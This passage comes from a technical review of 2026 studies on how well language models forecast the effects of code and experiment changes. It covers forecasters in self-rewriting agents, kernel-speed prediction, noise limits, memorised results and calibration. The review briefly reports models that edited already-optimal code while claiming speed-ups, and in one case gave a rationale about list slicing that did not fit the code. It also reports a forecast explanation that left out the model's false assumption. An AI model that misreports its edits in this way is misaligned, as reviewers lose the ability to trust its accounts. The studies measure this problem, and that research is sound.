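Combining two or three edits did not lower accuracy, which rose to 96.8% on functions with simple inputs and reached 99.2% on those with more complex inputs. The researchers suggest that the extra training data helped, and they had about 36 times as many cases for the simple functions. The result is encouraging for a team that can generate thousands of examples by automatically running small pieces of its own code. It doesn't carry over to a harness, where each example requires a full attempt at a task and the coding agent may take as many as 300 steps.

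### Revising a change before testing it

A forecast that is often wrong can still be useful if acting on it takes little effort. In *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026), an agent reconsiders a change before testing it if the forecast is unfavorable. The paper builds on HyperAgents, an earlier system in which one program contains both an agent that solves tasks and an agent that rewrites the program. Each rewrite produces a new version, and the system archives every version with its score.

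Xie and colleagues added a forecaster, which is a short program that sends questions to a fixed language model. It receives the current version and its results, the exact code edit, and the history of earlier edits. For coding tasks, it then gives the probability of four outcomes on every task:

- the agent's solution passes the tests
- the solution fails the tests
- the agent doesn't finish
- the agent finishes without submitting a solution

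The last three all score zero, but they need different repairs. In one case, an edit to the instructions had left some text outside its quotation marks, which made the program invalid. For every task, the forecaster gave an 88% probability that the agent would not finish. The rewriting agent checked the syntax and repaired the text, and the new version solved 11 tasks. The forecaster had caught another regression that was visible in the code.

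To decide whether a draft needs revising, the system averages the predicted success probabilities into a score. It then subtracts the forecaster's bias, the average amount by which its past predictions were too high. If the corrected score is below the current version's measured score, the system shows the forecast to the rewriting agent, which can revise the draft once.

Suppose past predictions have been 10 points too high on average, and the forecaster predicts that an edit will raise a version's score from 40% to 45%. The corrected prediction is 35%, which is below the current score, so the agent has to reconsider. The system then tests the resulting version regardless of its final forecast.

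Every five generations (rounds of rewriting and testing), the rewriting agent also proposes changes to the forecaster's code and instructions, based on the forecaster's past errors. The old forecaster stays in use while the system collects five more results. Both versions then predict those results using only the information available before each test. The new version replaces the old one only if its prediction loss on individual tasks is lower and its errors in predicting the overall score, after removing its average bias, are no larger. Memorising old results can't help the new version pass, because the five results didn't exist when the agent wrote it.

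In 19 of 28 comparisons on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, proposed forecasters had a lower prediction loss than the ones in use. This loss is mainly the Brier score extended to several outcomes. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result at least that good would happen about 4% of the time. But the comparisons come from only five runs, so the evidence is weaker than the 4% figure implies.

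In a separate test across four kinds of task, the last forecaster in a run had a loss 8.7% to 24.4% lower than the first. The test used edits from the first five generations of selected runs. Later forecasters may have learned from some of those results, so these percentages are less reliable than the comparisons on new data.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

A percentage reduction in loss doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were. The paper's appendix gives absolute figures for one set of five generations, in which an update reduced the loss from 0.6169 to 0.5951, or by 3.5%. The loss is a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The forecasts were only a little better than giving all four outcomes an equal chance, which would score 0.75. A forecaster that always gave a 50% chance each to passing and failing the tests would score 0.5 on every task that ended in either outcome.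 It would have done better than the updated forecaster if fewer than about one run in ten had ended without a solution.

The appendix also shows how the update changed one forecast. The agent's solution to a task called Beer Song failed its tests. The old forecaster had given it a 57% chance of passing, and the updated one gave it 32%. The updated forecaster had begun to count how often earlier agents solved each task, and it started from those rates. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning which tasks are hard, which doesn't require understanding the edit.

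Xie and colleagues also tested the forecaster with the code change hidden and everything else left in place. For 15 edits in two other fields, judging research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, the forecaster's loss was 16% lower when it could see the change. Seeing the edit therefore helped, but most of the forecaster's skill could have come from the current version's results and the history. These figures don't separate fixes from regressions, so they can't show whether the forecaster was any better at predicting harm than the editor in the study by Lin, Liu and colleagues.

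### Did the forecasts produce better agents?

Even these modest forecasts were associated with better agents. The researchers averaged each run's best score so far across 40 generations, so finding good versions early raised the average. On Polyglot, the median over five runs was 0.306 with selective revision and 0.210 for plain HyperAgents. On 166 new tasks, the starting agent solved 16.3%. The best agents improved on that by a median of 13.25 percentage points with selective revision and 5.42 points without it.

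These figures compare runs by number of generations, but a generation with forecasts uses many more tokens. A full run used about 170 million tokens with the forecaster and 49 million without it. With equal token budgets, the forecaster's advantage in average score fell from 46% to 10.9%.

The forecasts also account for only part of the improvement over plain HyperAgents, because reconsidering a draft helps by itself. In another version, the agent reconsidered every draft once without a forecast. Its median was about 0.26, so more than half of the improvement came without forecasts. The remaining difference of 0.044 has a 95% interval from −0.065 to 0.093, and five runs are too few to rule out chance.

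Forecasts look more useful in a comparison where the agent revised every draft whether or not it had them. The new versions solved an average of 36.5% of ten test tasks with forecasts and 29.25% without.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the forecasts for the coding runs, and the agent that solved the tasks ran on o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Stronger models might forecast better, but a stronger task-solving agent would leave fewer obvious faults for them to catch.

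### Speed-ups that may not exist

A change can also pass every test without delivering the benefit its author promised. This is especially likely when the promised benefit is speed, because ordinary tests check whether a program gives the right answer, not how long it takes.

Wilson, Kaiser and Musau (*Efficiency Hallucination*, 2026) gave nine models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families two solutions to each of five programming problems, one among the fastest that people had written and one deliberately slow. When asked to optimise the code for speed, every model edited every solution, even in the 45 cases where the code was already considered optimal.

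That request doesn't mention leaving the code alone, so the result partly reflects models following instructions. The researchers therefore used a second prompt to tell the models to suggest an edit only if they were more than 90% confident that it would improve speed, and otherwise to answer that the code was already optimal. The models now left 20 of the 45 optimal solutions (44.4%) alone and still edited all 45 slow ones.

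Under the second prompt, the models still made 70 edits, each of which implied more than 90% confidence, and 25 of those (36%) were to code that the researchers considered optimal. That share depends on the mix of code in the test, where half of the solutions were already fast.

Whether models correctly left code unchanged depended a good deal on the problem. Eight of the nine models did so for a simple loop that removes duplicates, but only one did for a solution that finds three-digit even numbers. GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained on all five problems, the larger GPT-5.4 on one, and Gemini 3.5 Flash on none. Wilson and colleagues see a pattern of larger models abstaining less, but five cases per model are too few to establish it.

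In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash claimed that its rewrite would avoid slicing a list (copying part of it), but the original code never sliced the list. A reviewer would need to read the code, not just the model's explanation, to find this mistake.

The researchers counted edits but did not measure whether the new code ran faster. Some of the "optimal" solutions may have had room for a small improvement, so 36% is only an estimate of how often the models predicted a speed-up without good reason.

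### Forecasting how fast a program will run

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of kernels, the small programs that carry out mathematical operations on a graphics processor (GPU). Teams that train large models work hard to make kernels faster, and an automated search may test thousands of versions.

The test set has 480 working kernels for six operations. For each kernel, a model reads its code and the code of a standard version, then predicts how their speeds compare. The model assigns a probability to each of eight ranges, from at least four times slower to more than four times faster. The kernels are spread about evenly over the ranges, so random guessing would pick the right range about 12.5% of the time.

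The researchers then imagined a search that runs only the kernels with the highest predicted speeds. They compared the fastest kernel it would find with the fastest in the whole set, and averaged the results over searches that run the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%.

| Model | Share of the best speed-up found | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 0.48 |
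| GPT-OSS-20B | 83% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 80% | 0.40 |

Gemini 3 Flash ranked the kernels best, but its stated confidence was the least reliable, off by an average of 62 percentage points. If all of that gap is overconfidence, the model picked the right range at most 38% of the time. Its rankings can still guide a search, which only needs the fastest kernels to be near the top. The model would be much less help to a developer who wanted to know whether one particular kernel was twice as fast.

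The shares in the middle column may also be partly due to luck. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the search found 77% of the best speed-up by running only the 5% of kernels the model ranked highest, or 24 kernels if the search ranks all 480 together. About one kernel in eight is more than four times faster than the standard version, so a random choice of 24 would usually include about three that fast.

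The researchers then used the predictions in a real search. It wrote four times as many kernels as the ordinary search but ran only the quarter with the highest predictions, so both used the same number of measurements. It found a faster kernel for three of the six operations and did about equally well on one. On the other two, its best kernel was about 5% and 7% slower.

### Improvements on the latest version

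Comparing each kernel with a fixed standard version makes the task easier than it is in most searches. A developer usually wants to know whether a change improves on the current version, which may already be very fast. Khan and colleagues tested this harder task by giving models 1,347 pairs of a kernel and an edited version of it, and asking them to identify the edits that produced a large speed-up.

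| Speed-up over the previous version | Share of edits that achieved it | Average precision of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.25 times | 9% | 0.20 |
| At least 1.5 times | 6% | 0.39 |
| At least 2 times | 3% | 0.31 |

Average precision measures how well a model places the successful edits at the top of its ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of successful edits. The models scored two to ten times as high as random rankings, but they gave many false alarms, and Khan and colleagues conclude that each predicted improvement still has to be confirmed on a GPU. The fix predictions for harness edits were also much better than random lists but still wrong about two times in three.

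Training can make a model's confidence more useful. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning, first rewarding it only for naming the right range. This made high confidence a worse guide to accuracy. When they added the Brier score to the reward, higher confidence almost always went with smaller errors, and the model's rankings improved slightly. The average error of its single best guess still grew, so the training mostly improved how it spread its probabilities.

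The paper also includes GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning for one bad forecast. The model predicted that a kernel would most likely run more than four times faster than the standard version, but the two ran at the same speed. It had assumed that a common function for multiplying arrays was slow and that replacing it would bring a large gain. In this case, the function and its replacement call the same fast code. The false assumption appears in the model's full reasoning but not in the short explanation submitted with the forecast, so a developer who read only the explanation could not have spotted the mistake.

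## How much do noise and remembered results distort the accuracy figures?

If results vary from run to run, even a perfect forecaster will sometimes look wrong, so the accuracy figure will be too low. The figure will be too high if the model has already read the results, or if the test cases are easier to predict than the changes an agent proposes in ordinary use.

### The limit that noise sets

Suppose each change has a true effect t, the average effect it would have over many runs. Across changes, t has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. A single experiment measures t + e, where e is random noise with a standard deviation of σ. (In the results from Bansal and colleagues, σ meant the spread of actual changes.) The best possible forecaster knows t for every change but can't know e.

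If the noise is independent of the true effects, the measured effects have a variance of τ² + σ². The forecaster can account for only the τ² part, so

- best R² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The square root of this, ρ, is the correlation between true and measured effects.

For direction accuracy, assume also that t and e both follow bell curves. Plot each change as a point, with t/τ on the horizontal axis and e/σ on the vertical axis. The cloud of points is round, so a point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The forecaster gets the direction wrong when t and t + e have opposite signs. Those points fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos ρ, which together make up a share arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. Therefore

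- best direction accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

| Noise relative to the spread of true effects | Best R² | Best direction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| σ = τ/4 | 0.94 | 92% |
| σ = τ/2 | 0.80 | 85% |
| σ = τ | 0.50 | 75% |
| σ = 2τ | 0.20 | 65% |

In the road-sign example, the noise in the difference between two single runs was about 0.42 points. If the true effects of the proposed changes also had a spread of 0.42 points, a perfect forecaster would get the direction right only 75% of the time. Averaging four runs of each program would halve the noise and raise this limit to 85%.

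The same formula gives the limit for pairwise accuracy, with σ as the noise in one program's score, because comparing two programs doubles both variances.

The R² formula works for any distribution of true effects, but the direction formula works only for a bell curve. If most changes do almost nothing and a few do a lot, the limit on direction accuracy can be lower than the table suggests, because noise determines the measured sign of the tiny effects.

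If a team knows the highest R² that the noise allows, it can correct for the noise by dividing the measured R² by that limit. This gives the forecaster's R² against the true effects, as long as the noise is unrelated to the predictions. If the limit were 0.80, Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 would become 0.61.

### How noisy were the experiments?

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once, and they acknowledge that they don't know what a perfect predictor would score. Their results still put a rough upper bound on the noise, because noise limits the R² a forecaster can reach without luck. The pooled R² of 0.49 means noise probably accounts for no more than about half of the variation. On toxic comments, where Opus 5.5 reached 0.94, noise can account for only about 6%. On dog breeds, its 0.39 could reflect noisy results, poor predictions or both.

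At least one of their programs, the dog-breed classifier, sets its random seed in the code. Running such a program again may give exactly the same score, but luck still plays a part because the chosen seed may happen to suit one version better than another, and nobody could predict that from reading the code.

Wang and colleagues also ran each change once, but they repeated the unchanged baseline in seven of their nine settings. The next table compares the variation between those baseline runs with the errors of Opus 5 when it had past records. The column for a perfect forecaster is a calculation that assumes an exactly known baseline score and bell-curve noise, for which the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations.

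| Setting | Baseline runs | Standard deviation | Average error of a perfect forecaster | Average error of Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M (bits per byte) | 3 | 0.0054 | 0.0043 | 0.0093 |
| OLMo3-190M (bits per byte) | 3 | 0.0052 | 0.0041 | 0.0086 |
| Qwen3 (bits per byte) | 3 | 0.0051 | 0.0040 | 0.0078 |
| Marin (bits per byte) | 3 | 0.0034 | 0.0027 | 0.0082 |
| Nanochat (bits per byte) | 3 | 0.0057 | 0.0045 | 0.0270 |
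| Mathematics training (percentage points) | 21 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Text-generation speed (tokens per second) | 4 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

(In the five bits-per-byte settings, the records came from other settings. In the last two, they came from the same setting.)

In four of the seven settings, noise in the results would give even a perfect forecaster about half of Opus 5's error. Because independent errors add up as squares, removing that noise would reduce Opus 5's error by much less than half. On Qwen3, the error would fall only from 0.0078 to about 0.0067, so most of it comes from Opus 5's own forecasts.

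These noise estimates are rough, because with only three runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Wang and colleagues also warn that a changed program may vary more or less than the baseline. But noise can't have been overwhelming on OLMo3-100M. Opus 5 reached a Spearman correlation of 0.90 there with records from the same setting, which would be very unlikely under the bell-curve model if σ were much more than half of τ.

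Teams can't reliably estimate noise from single runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studies small language models trained with 16 combinations of design choices. With only one run of each combination, the researchers had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, assuming that most choices made no difference. This gave 0.0102 nats (a unit of prediction error), while repeated runs gave 0.0036, about a third as much. The single-run estimate probably included some real effects.

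The error bars on published results can be too narrow. The choice of questions alone gives a 1,000-question benchmark a margin of error of about ±3.4 percentage points. The usual error bar leaves out variation between training runs, which was roughly twice as large in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. For the pairs they took from published tables, Wen and colleagues chose each winner by a majority of benchmarks, which reduces the effect of any one set of questions. But if a paper tests the same trained model on every benchmark, one lucky training run can raise all of its scores.

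Jaffe and Sherburn reran some of the changed experiments to estimate the unavoidable error. They also found that the strongest human experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, so its records probably contain more lucky results than the experts' records do.

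Zheng and colleagues suggest 72.2% as a different ceiling for a model that only reads the code. This is the share of pairs in which validation scores identify the better program. However, the correct answers come from test scores, so a model could exceed 72.2% by recognising when a program fitted its validation data too closely. The limit set by noise depends on how much test scores vary between runs of the same program, which can't be estimated from these data because each program has only one score.

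### Could the models have remembered the answers?

A model's training text may include the paper that reports a result, the winning entry in a competition or a discussion of which methods worked. Accuracy that comes from remembering such text is weak evidence of how well the model would predict the result of a new experiment.

To limit the effect of remembered results, Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to be newer than GPT-4.1's training text. The model could still know a lot about the older idea, but so would a human forecaster. A bigger weakness is that papers often circulate as drafts before a conference publishes them, so a date rule is only safe if it uses the date of the earliest public version.

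The protection also weakens with newer models. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on many of the papers in the test, so a high score on the same pairs would no longer be good evidence that newer models predict better.

Unpublished ideas avoid this problem, but they are expensive to test. Wen and colleagues' system got 21 of 33 unpublished pairs right (64%), compared with 77% of published pairs. If its true accuracy were 77% on both, it would get 21 or fewer of the unpublished pairs right about 6% of the time. The drop could therefore be bad luck, or the system may have had some hidden help on the published ideas.

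Bansal and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues used newly written programs. Zheng and colleagues say that their programs do not appear in any training text, which should be true of the code and its scores. But the tasks come from old competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset and often share their solutions. A language model may remember what kind of program won a competition, which would help it predict results for that competition but not for a company's private data.

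Opus 5.5 accurately forecast the gain from the username column in the free-pizza task, but it is hard to tell whether the model reasoned from the column's name or remembered reading about the column in a discussion of the competition. The agents that implemented the changes were told not to search for solutions online, but that doesn't change what a model has already learned.

Zheng and colleagues found that a report on the data helped the model. This is some indirect evidence that the model wasn't relying on memory, because a model that already remembered the dataset well would have gained less from the report. The model could still have remembered which methods won without remembering the details of the data.

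A more direct test for remembered results compares a model's predictions of results from before its training cutoff with its predictions of results from after it. In Park and colleagues' study of benchmark scores, GPT-5 did about equally well on both. Models may still be remembering results on the competition tasks, because the data and discussions for those tasks are years old. A similar test there would need new competitions.

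Among the larger studies, Jaffe and Sherburn's has the strongest protection against remembered results. They wrote their research problems from scratch, checked that no solutions existed online and have kept the problems private, so neither the problems nor their results should be in any training text. But this also means other researchers can't inspect the problems or repeat the test.

A prompt that contains past results can also leak the answer. Wang and colleagues sensibly told the model not to infer anything from the order of the records or from what was missing, but nobody can be sure that a model follows such an instruction.

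### Are the test cases like an agent's own proposals?

Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to its baselines. The result tables that Wen and colleagues used therefore probably contain many wins for the newer idea, and a model could score well by picking whichever idea seemed newer. They found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won.

That check can't recover ideas that researchers tried and abandoned, and an agent's proposals include many such ideas. Zheng and colleagues found that, in searches by the agent AIDE, changes meant to improve a program raised its test score only about 30% of the time.

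The share of changes that help affects how far a developer can trust a prediction, even if the forecaster's skill stays the same. Suppose a forecaster correctly identifies 80% of the changes that help and 80% of those that don't. Its direction accuracy is then 80% in any collection, but its individual verdicts vary in reliability:

| Share of changes that help | "This will help" is right | "This won't help" is right |
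|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in AIDE's searches | 63% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 88%, as when Fable 5.1 tried to improve the score | 97% | 35% |

In the last row, a developer who followed the forecaster's advice to reject changes would mostly reject good ones.

Bansal and colleagues asked models for harmful changes in half of their requests, and a predictor might recognise which proposals came from those requests. When asked to worsen the score, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra improved it only 15% of the time, and Kimi K3 did so 27% of the time. Given these rates and the success rates for the other half, a predictor that knew only which instruction produced each idea would get the direction of the change right about 74% of the time. As predictors, GLM-5.3 scored 72%, GPT-6 Astra 76% and Opus 5.5 82%.

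The predictors didn't see the instructions, and recognising a bad idea takes skill. But an ordinary loop doesn't provide that clue, because every proposal is meant to help.

A large number of pairs can also make a result look more certain than it is. Zheng and colleagues' 18,438 pairs come from only 895 programs, so each program appears in about 41 pairs on average. If a model misjudges one program, it may get dozens of pairs wrong. The pairs also come from only 26 tasks, and accuracy varied widely between tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 76.4% of pairs for matching patent phrases but only 38.7% for predicting forest cover, and it scored below 50% on seven tasks.

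The published overall accuracy is 61.5% ± 0.2 points, but that margin covers only the variation between three runs of the predictor. Treating the 26 tasks as the independent units gives a standard error of about 2 points and a 95% interval from roughly 57% to 66%. The model still clearly beats guessing, but its accuracy on a new task is likely to be quite different from the average.

Zheng and colleagues also removed programs that crashed and limited how many used the same popular method. Both steps make the collection less like a real search's output, where many candidates crash or closely resemble each other. Similarity between candidates may not matter much, since DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 60.4% of pairs from the same search and 61.7% of pairs from different ones. Leaving out crashes matters more, because Ko and colleagues found that a predictor trained only on successful runs is least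 accurate on faulty programs.

Leaving out near-ties, as Mule et al. and Foster et al. did, raises accuracy because the remaining pairs are easier to judge and noise is less likely to have changed which option won. But an agent that makes small improvements to a good program will produce many near-ties.

Jaffe and Sherburn's forecasting test is closer to ordinary use because models and human experts chose its experiments while trying to solve a problem. But Jaffe and Sherburn excluded failed experiments and any whose description referred to an earlier one. That probably removed many small follow-up changes, which are common in an autoresearch loop.

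The table below summarises how the main studies obtained their results and guarded against remembered ones.

| Study | Prediction | Source of results | Repeated runs | Protection against remembered results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Better of two ideas | Conference papers | As in the papers | At least one newer idea per pair; 33 unpublished pairs |
| Park and colleagues | Benchmark score | Published papers | As in the papers | Newer papers, some not yet in search engines |
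| Zheng and colleagues | Better of two programs | 26 public competition tasks | One score per program | New programs, but old tasks |
| Bansal and colleagues | Score after a change | Eight public competition tasks | None | New changes, but old tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | Gain from a change | Their own experiments in nine settings | Baselines only, in seven settings | New results; no near-duplicates in records from other settings |
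| Ko and colleagues | Errors, printed text and score | 17 public competition tasks | One result per program | No detected near-duplicates, but old tasks |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Next score in a series | Experiments by models and human experts | 24 experiments, nine times each | Unpublished problems |
| Lin, Liu and colleagues | Tasks fixed and broken | Harness edits tested on Terminal-Bench 2 | Two attempts per task | New edits, but public tasks |

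## How often are confident predictions wrong?

A developer can't tell from average accuracy which predictions to trust. Suppose a model correctly predicts the results of 80 out of 100 code changes. If its confidence is low mainly on the 20 it gets wrong, the developer can test those and skip the rest. If its confidence is the same on all 100, the developer doesn't know which 20 to test.

### Three signs of confidence

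Researchers use three different signs of a model's confidence. For the mirror-image change to the road-sign program, they could look like this:

- The model writes that there is an 80% chance that the score will fall.
- The model writes that the score will "fall", and its internal calculations gave that word a 95% chance of coming next. (A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token.)
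- Someone asks the model whether mirror images or longer training will score higher, then asks again with the two options swapped. The model picks longer training both times.

A stated probability is generated text and may not match how often the model is right. Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not whether the claim is true. If a model picks the same option when the two options are shown in both orders, its choice doesn't depend on position, but a model with a consistent bias will also pick the same option both times.

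Some errors come with no stated confidence to check, as when the harness editor failed to warn of a regression.

### Forecasts with a stated confidence

The most favourable evidence comes from the study of paired machine-learning programs, in which the model stated a confidence between 0 and 1 with each choice. Zheng and colleagues report that accuracy rose with confidence, and they describe the model as well calibrated.

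A model can be more accurate when it is more confident and still be badly overconfident, for example if it is right 55% of the time when it states 70% confidence and 65% of the time when it states 90%. The model in this test was right on 61.3% of the 2,292 pairs, so its confidence would also average 61.3% if it were calibrated. Confidence in a choice between two options should never be below 50%, so at most 57% of the choices could then have a confidence of 70% or more, the threshold that the search agent ForeAgent uses. If many more than that pass the threshold, the model is overconfident.

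ForeAgent may only need its accuracy to rise with its confidence, because it runs the predicted winner anyway. Someone who wants to skip the run needs to know how often predictions made with a confidence of 0.7 are correct.

Park and colleagues also asked models how confident they were in each forecast of a benchmark score, and sorted the answers into ten levels. As they raised the minimum confidence level, the average error of the remaining forecasts tended to fall. For GPT-5, it fell from about 15 points over all forecasts to 9.9 at a high threshold.

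The test on newly released papers gives a simple split. The figure for the less confident forecasts is calculated from the other two.

| GPT-5's stated confidence | Forecasts | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 23 | 9.3 points |
| 50% or lower | 56 | about 16 points |
| All | 79 | about 14 points |

The confident forecasts were clearly more accurate, but they made up only 29% of the total, and their error of 9.3 points is still too large for judging most changes to a program. The confident cases may also have been easier to predict.

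This result doesn't show calibration in the strict sense either. A numeric forecast is almost never exactly right, so "60% confident" has no definite meaning unless the forecaster gives a margin of error. Park and colleagues don't claim perfect calibration.

GPT-5's confidence was a better guide to whether its predictions were right for papers from 2023 and 2024 than for papers from 2025, even though its overall accuracy was about the same in both periods. Raising the confidence threshold reduced the error more on the older papers. The researchers suggest that this is because GPT-5's training data included more similar examples from that period.

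Before search engines had indexed the paper, the researchers also had GPT-5 forecast its own average error in the study. It predicted 16.0 points, and the measured error was 14.7. GPT-5 correctly predicted that its error would be large, but a single forecast is weak evidence that it can reliably estimate its own error.

### Late in a search, more verdicts and more errors

Ji and Ding tested whether a model's predictions about a program remain reliable as an autoresearch loop accumulates successful changes to that program. They built their test from the public logs of AutoSOTA, a system in which an agent takes the code of a published machine-learning paper and tries to improve the paper's results.

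The agent's changes succeeded less often as these searches went on. In the first two rounds, 70% of its changes improved the score, compared with 43% from the sixth round onwards. The average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

The test has 366 pairs of changes from 39 tasks. In 296 pairs, both changes started from the same baseline and only one improved the score. In the other 70, both changes improved the score, and the correct answer is the change with the larger gain. These 70 are a rougher test because the second change may build on a program that already includes the first.

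A separate model that didn't know the results wrote the reason given for each change. Three models, hy3-preview, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4, judge every pair in both orders, and the published figures are averages across the three.

When the judges had no record of earlier attempts, their selective accuracy fell from 82.8% early in the search to 56.9% once the program had accumulated three or more successful changes. Over the same period, their coverage rose from 76% to 85%. Ji and Ding call this combination the confidence cliff.

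Coverage times selective accuracy is the share of all pairs that the judges got right, and coverage times the error rate is the share they got wrong.

| Stage of the search | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no record of past attempts | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Late, no record of past attempts | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Late, with similar past attempts | 64% | 13% | 23% |

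Wrong verdicts rose from 13% to 37% of all pairs, even though the judge's verdicts became more consistent. A team that measured only consistency would have concluded that the judge was becoming more reliable.

These late errors were systematic. The judges agreed with themselves 85% of the time when the order of the two changes was swapped, whereas a judge that guessed at random would do so only half the time and one that always picked the first option never would. The judges must therefore have had stable reasons for preferring one change to the other, but those reasons led to the wrong change almost as often as to the right one. They may have relied on what usually helps a program of this kind, although the loop had already made the obvious improvements. The study doesn't test that explanation.

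### How much history should the judge see?

Ji and Ding address this by showing the judge a few results from the same search. For each proposed change, their system retrieves earlier attempts with sufficiently similar descriptions. The judge sees one line per attempt, giving the change and whether it worked. They compared this with other ways of presenting the history. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

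| What the judge sees in late decisions | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong verdicts, share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 85% | 56.9% | 37% |
| The full history | 80% | 70.8% | 23% |
| The model's own reflections on past attempts | 90% | 74.1% | 23% |
| A summary written by a language model | 78% | 80.9% | 15% |
| Similar past attempts only | 77% | 83.5% | 13% |

Any history was much better than none, but the full history left almost twice as many wrong verdicts as the selected attempts. Reflections produced the highest coverage, but their accuracy was too low to justify it. The summary and the selected attempts differed little in performance, though the summary needs an extra model request at every step.

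The judges improved mostly by choosing better, rather than by abstaining more often. On late pairs where they gave a verdict both with and without the selected attempts, the attempts raised their accuracy from 63.4% to 82.5%.

Selective accuracy fell to 78.9% when the judge saw only successful attempts, to 76.1% when it saw only failures, and to 77.5% when it saw the similar changes without their outcomes.

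Adding the recorded reason for each failure lowered the judge's accuracy from 83.5% to 80.6%, and accuracy was only 54.8% on the pairs where a reason was available. A recorded reason may be plausible but wrong, or it may apply to one change and not to a similar one. A team that feeds old impact assessments back to a model could run into the same problem, and might do better to give it only the changes and their measured results.

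Avoiding changes that resemble past failures doesn't work either. Ji and Ding tried a rule that always picks the change less similar to past failures, and it was right on 52.4% of all the pairs it decided and 47.8% of the late ones. In one live search, lowering a setting called weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 worsened the score, but raising it in three steps to 0.35 improved the score each time. The rule would have counted against these increases because they resembled the failed change.

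### How firm is the late result?

Ji and Ding don't state how many of the 366 pairs belong to the late group. There are at least 23, because their similarity rule reached a decision on that many late pairs. An upper estimate comes from the judges' selective accuracy over all pairs without history, which was 77.6%. If accuracy was 82.8% everywhere outside the late group, a fifth of the verdicts must have been on late pairs, where accuracy was 56.9% (0.8 × 82.8 + 0.2 × 56.9 = 77.6). That would be about 60 verdicts per judge on about 70 pairs. If accuracy had already begun to fall after one or two successes, the late group is smaller.

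With 60 verdicts, the 95% interval around 56.9% runs from about 44% to 69%. With the 20 verdicts that 23 pairs would yield, it runs from about 35% to 79%. Both ranges exclude 82.8%, the second only narrowly, so the fall is probably real but its size is uncertain. Using three judges adds little precision because all three judged the same pairs. The 2.6-point advantage of selected attempts over a summary amounts to one or two verdicts, too few to show which is better.

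The researchers also acknowledge that they did not assign depth at random. Late decisions may involve different kinds of change, less room for improvement or harder tasks, and any of these could lower accuracy even if the accumulated successes do not. The late group also includes only searches that had produced at least three successes.

Most of the fall occurred because the judges without history lacked the information to predict late results. After seeing similar attempts, the judges reached 83.5% on late pairs, so those results were largely predictable. Noise may explain some of the fall, because late gains are tiny and a change counts as a success if it improves the score at all.

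The benefit of history is better established than the effect of depth, because every form of history was tested on the same pairs. The benefit is also consistent with the large gains Wang and colleagues found when they gave Opus 5 past results from the same setting.

### Results in live searches

The researchers then used the judge in real searches, starting with Karpathy's loop for training a small language model. They compared four ways of choosing which experiments to run, with five searches for each. Each search had 100 experiments, with 30 minutes per experiment.

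| Method | Average improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|
| Propose one change and run it | 7.1% |
| Propose five and run the first | 6.9% |
| Propose five and run the judge's choice | 8.4% |
| Propose five and run the judge's choice, with similar past attempts | 10.7% |

Proposing more changes didn't help by itself. Choosing among them added 1.5 points, and using past attempts added another 2.3. The version with past attempts beat the version without them in all five comparisons.

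After 30 experiments, the version with past attempts had improved the score by 8.9%, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary loop. Much of its early lead came from finding one change sooner, a smaller batch size (the amount of data the model processes before each adjustment). The ordinary loop largely stopped improving after about 50 experiments, while the version with past attempts kept improving.

Two other searches compared only the ordinary loop with the full method. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs to classify, the full method improved accuracy by 2.85% and the ordinary loop by 2.10%. On ETTh1, a set of electrical transformer measurements to forecast, the full method cut the error by 54.0% and the ordinary loop by 40.1%. The full method reached the ordinary loop's final score after 54 experiments on CIFAR-10 and 63 on ETTh1, saving between a third and a half of the training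 runs. The full method finished ahead in nine of ten comparisons. These searches don't show how much of the gain came from proposing more changes, choosing between them or remembering results.

The comparison also leaves out the time needed to generate the longer list of proposals and run the judge's requests. This time is small next to a 30-minute training run but would matter if each test took seconds.

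The live results support using the judge to choose what to run. They don't measure how often its late verdicts were wrong, because the loop ran only the changes the judge picked. They also provide little evidence on whether changes can be adopted untested, since the loop tested every chosen change with a training run and discarded those that didn't help.

### Confidence in code that the model wrote

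Two studies of code examine token probabilities as a measure of a model's confidence in a program or edit it has just written, rather than in a forecast of how a change will affect a score. They are relevant here because an agent that proposes a change could use these probabilities to decide whether to test it.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write short Python programs. Automatic tests checked whether each program worked. The researchers averaged each program's token probabilities.

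Confidence was nearly the same for working and faulty programs. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 tasks, it averaged 0.962 for CodeLlama's working programs and 0.956 for its faulty ones. For only the least confident tenth of the tokens, the averages were somewhat further apart, at 0.703 and 0.651, but the two groups still overlapped a lot.

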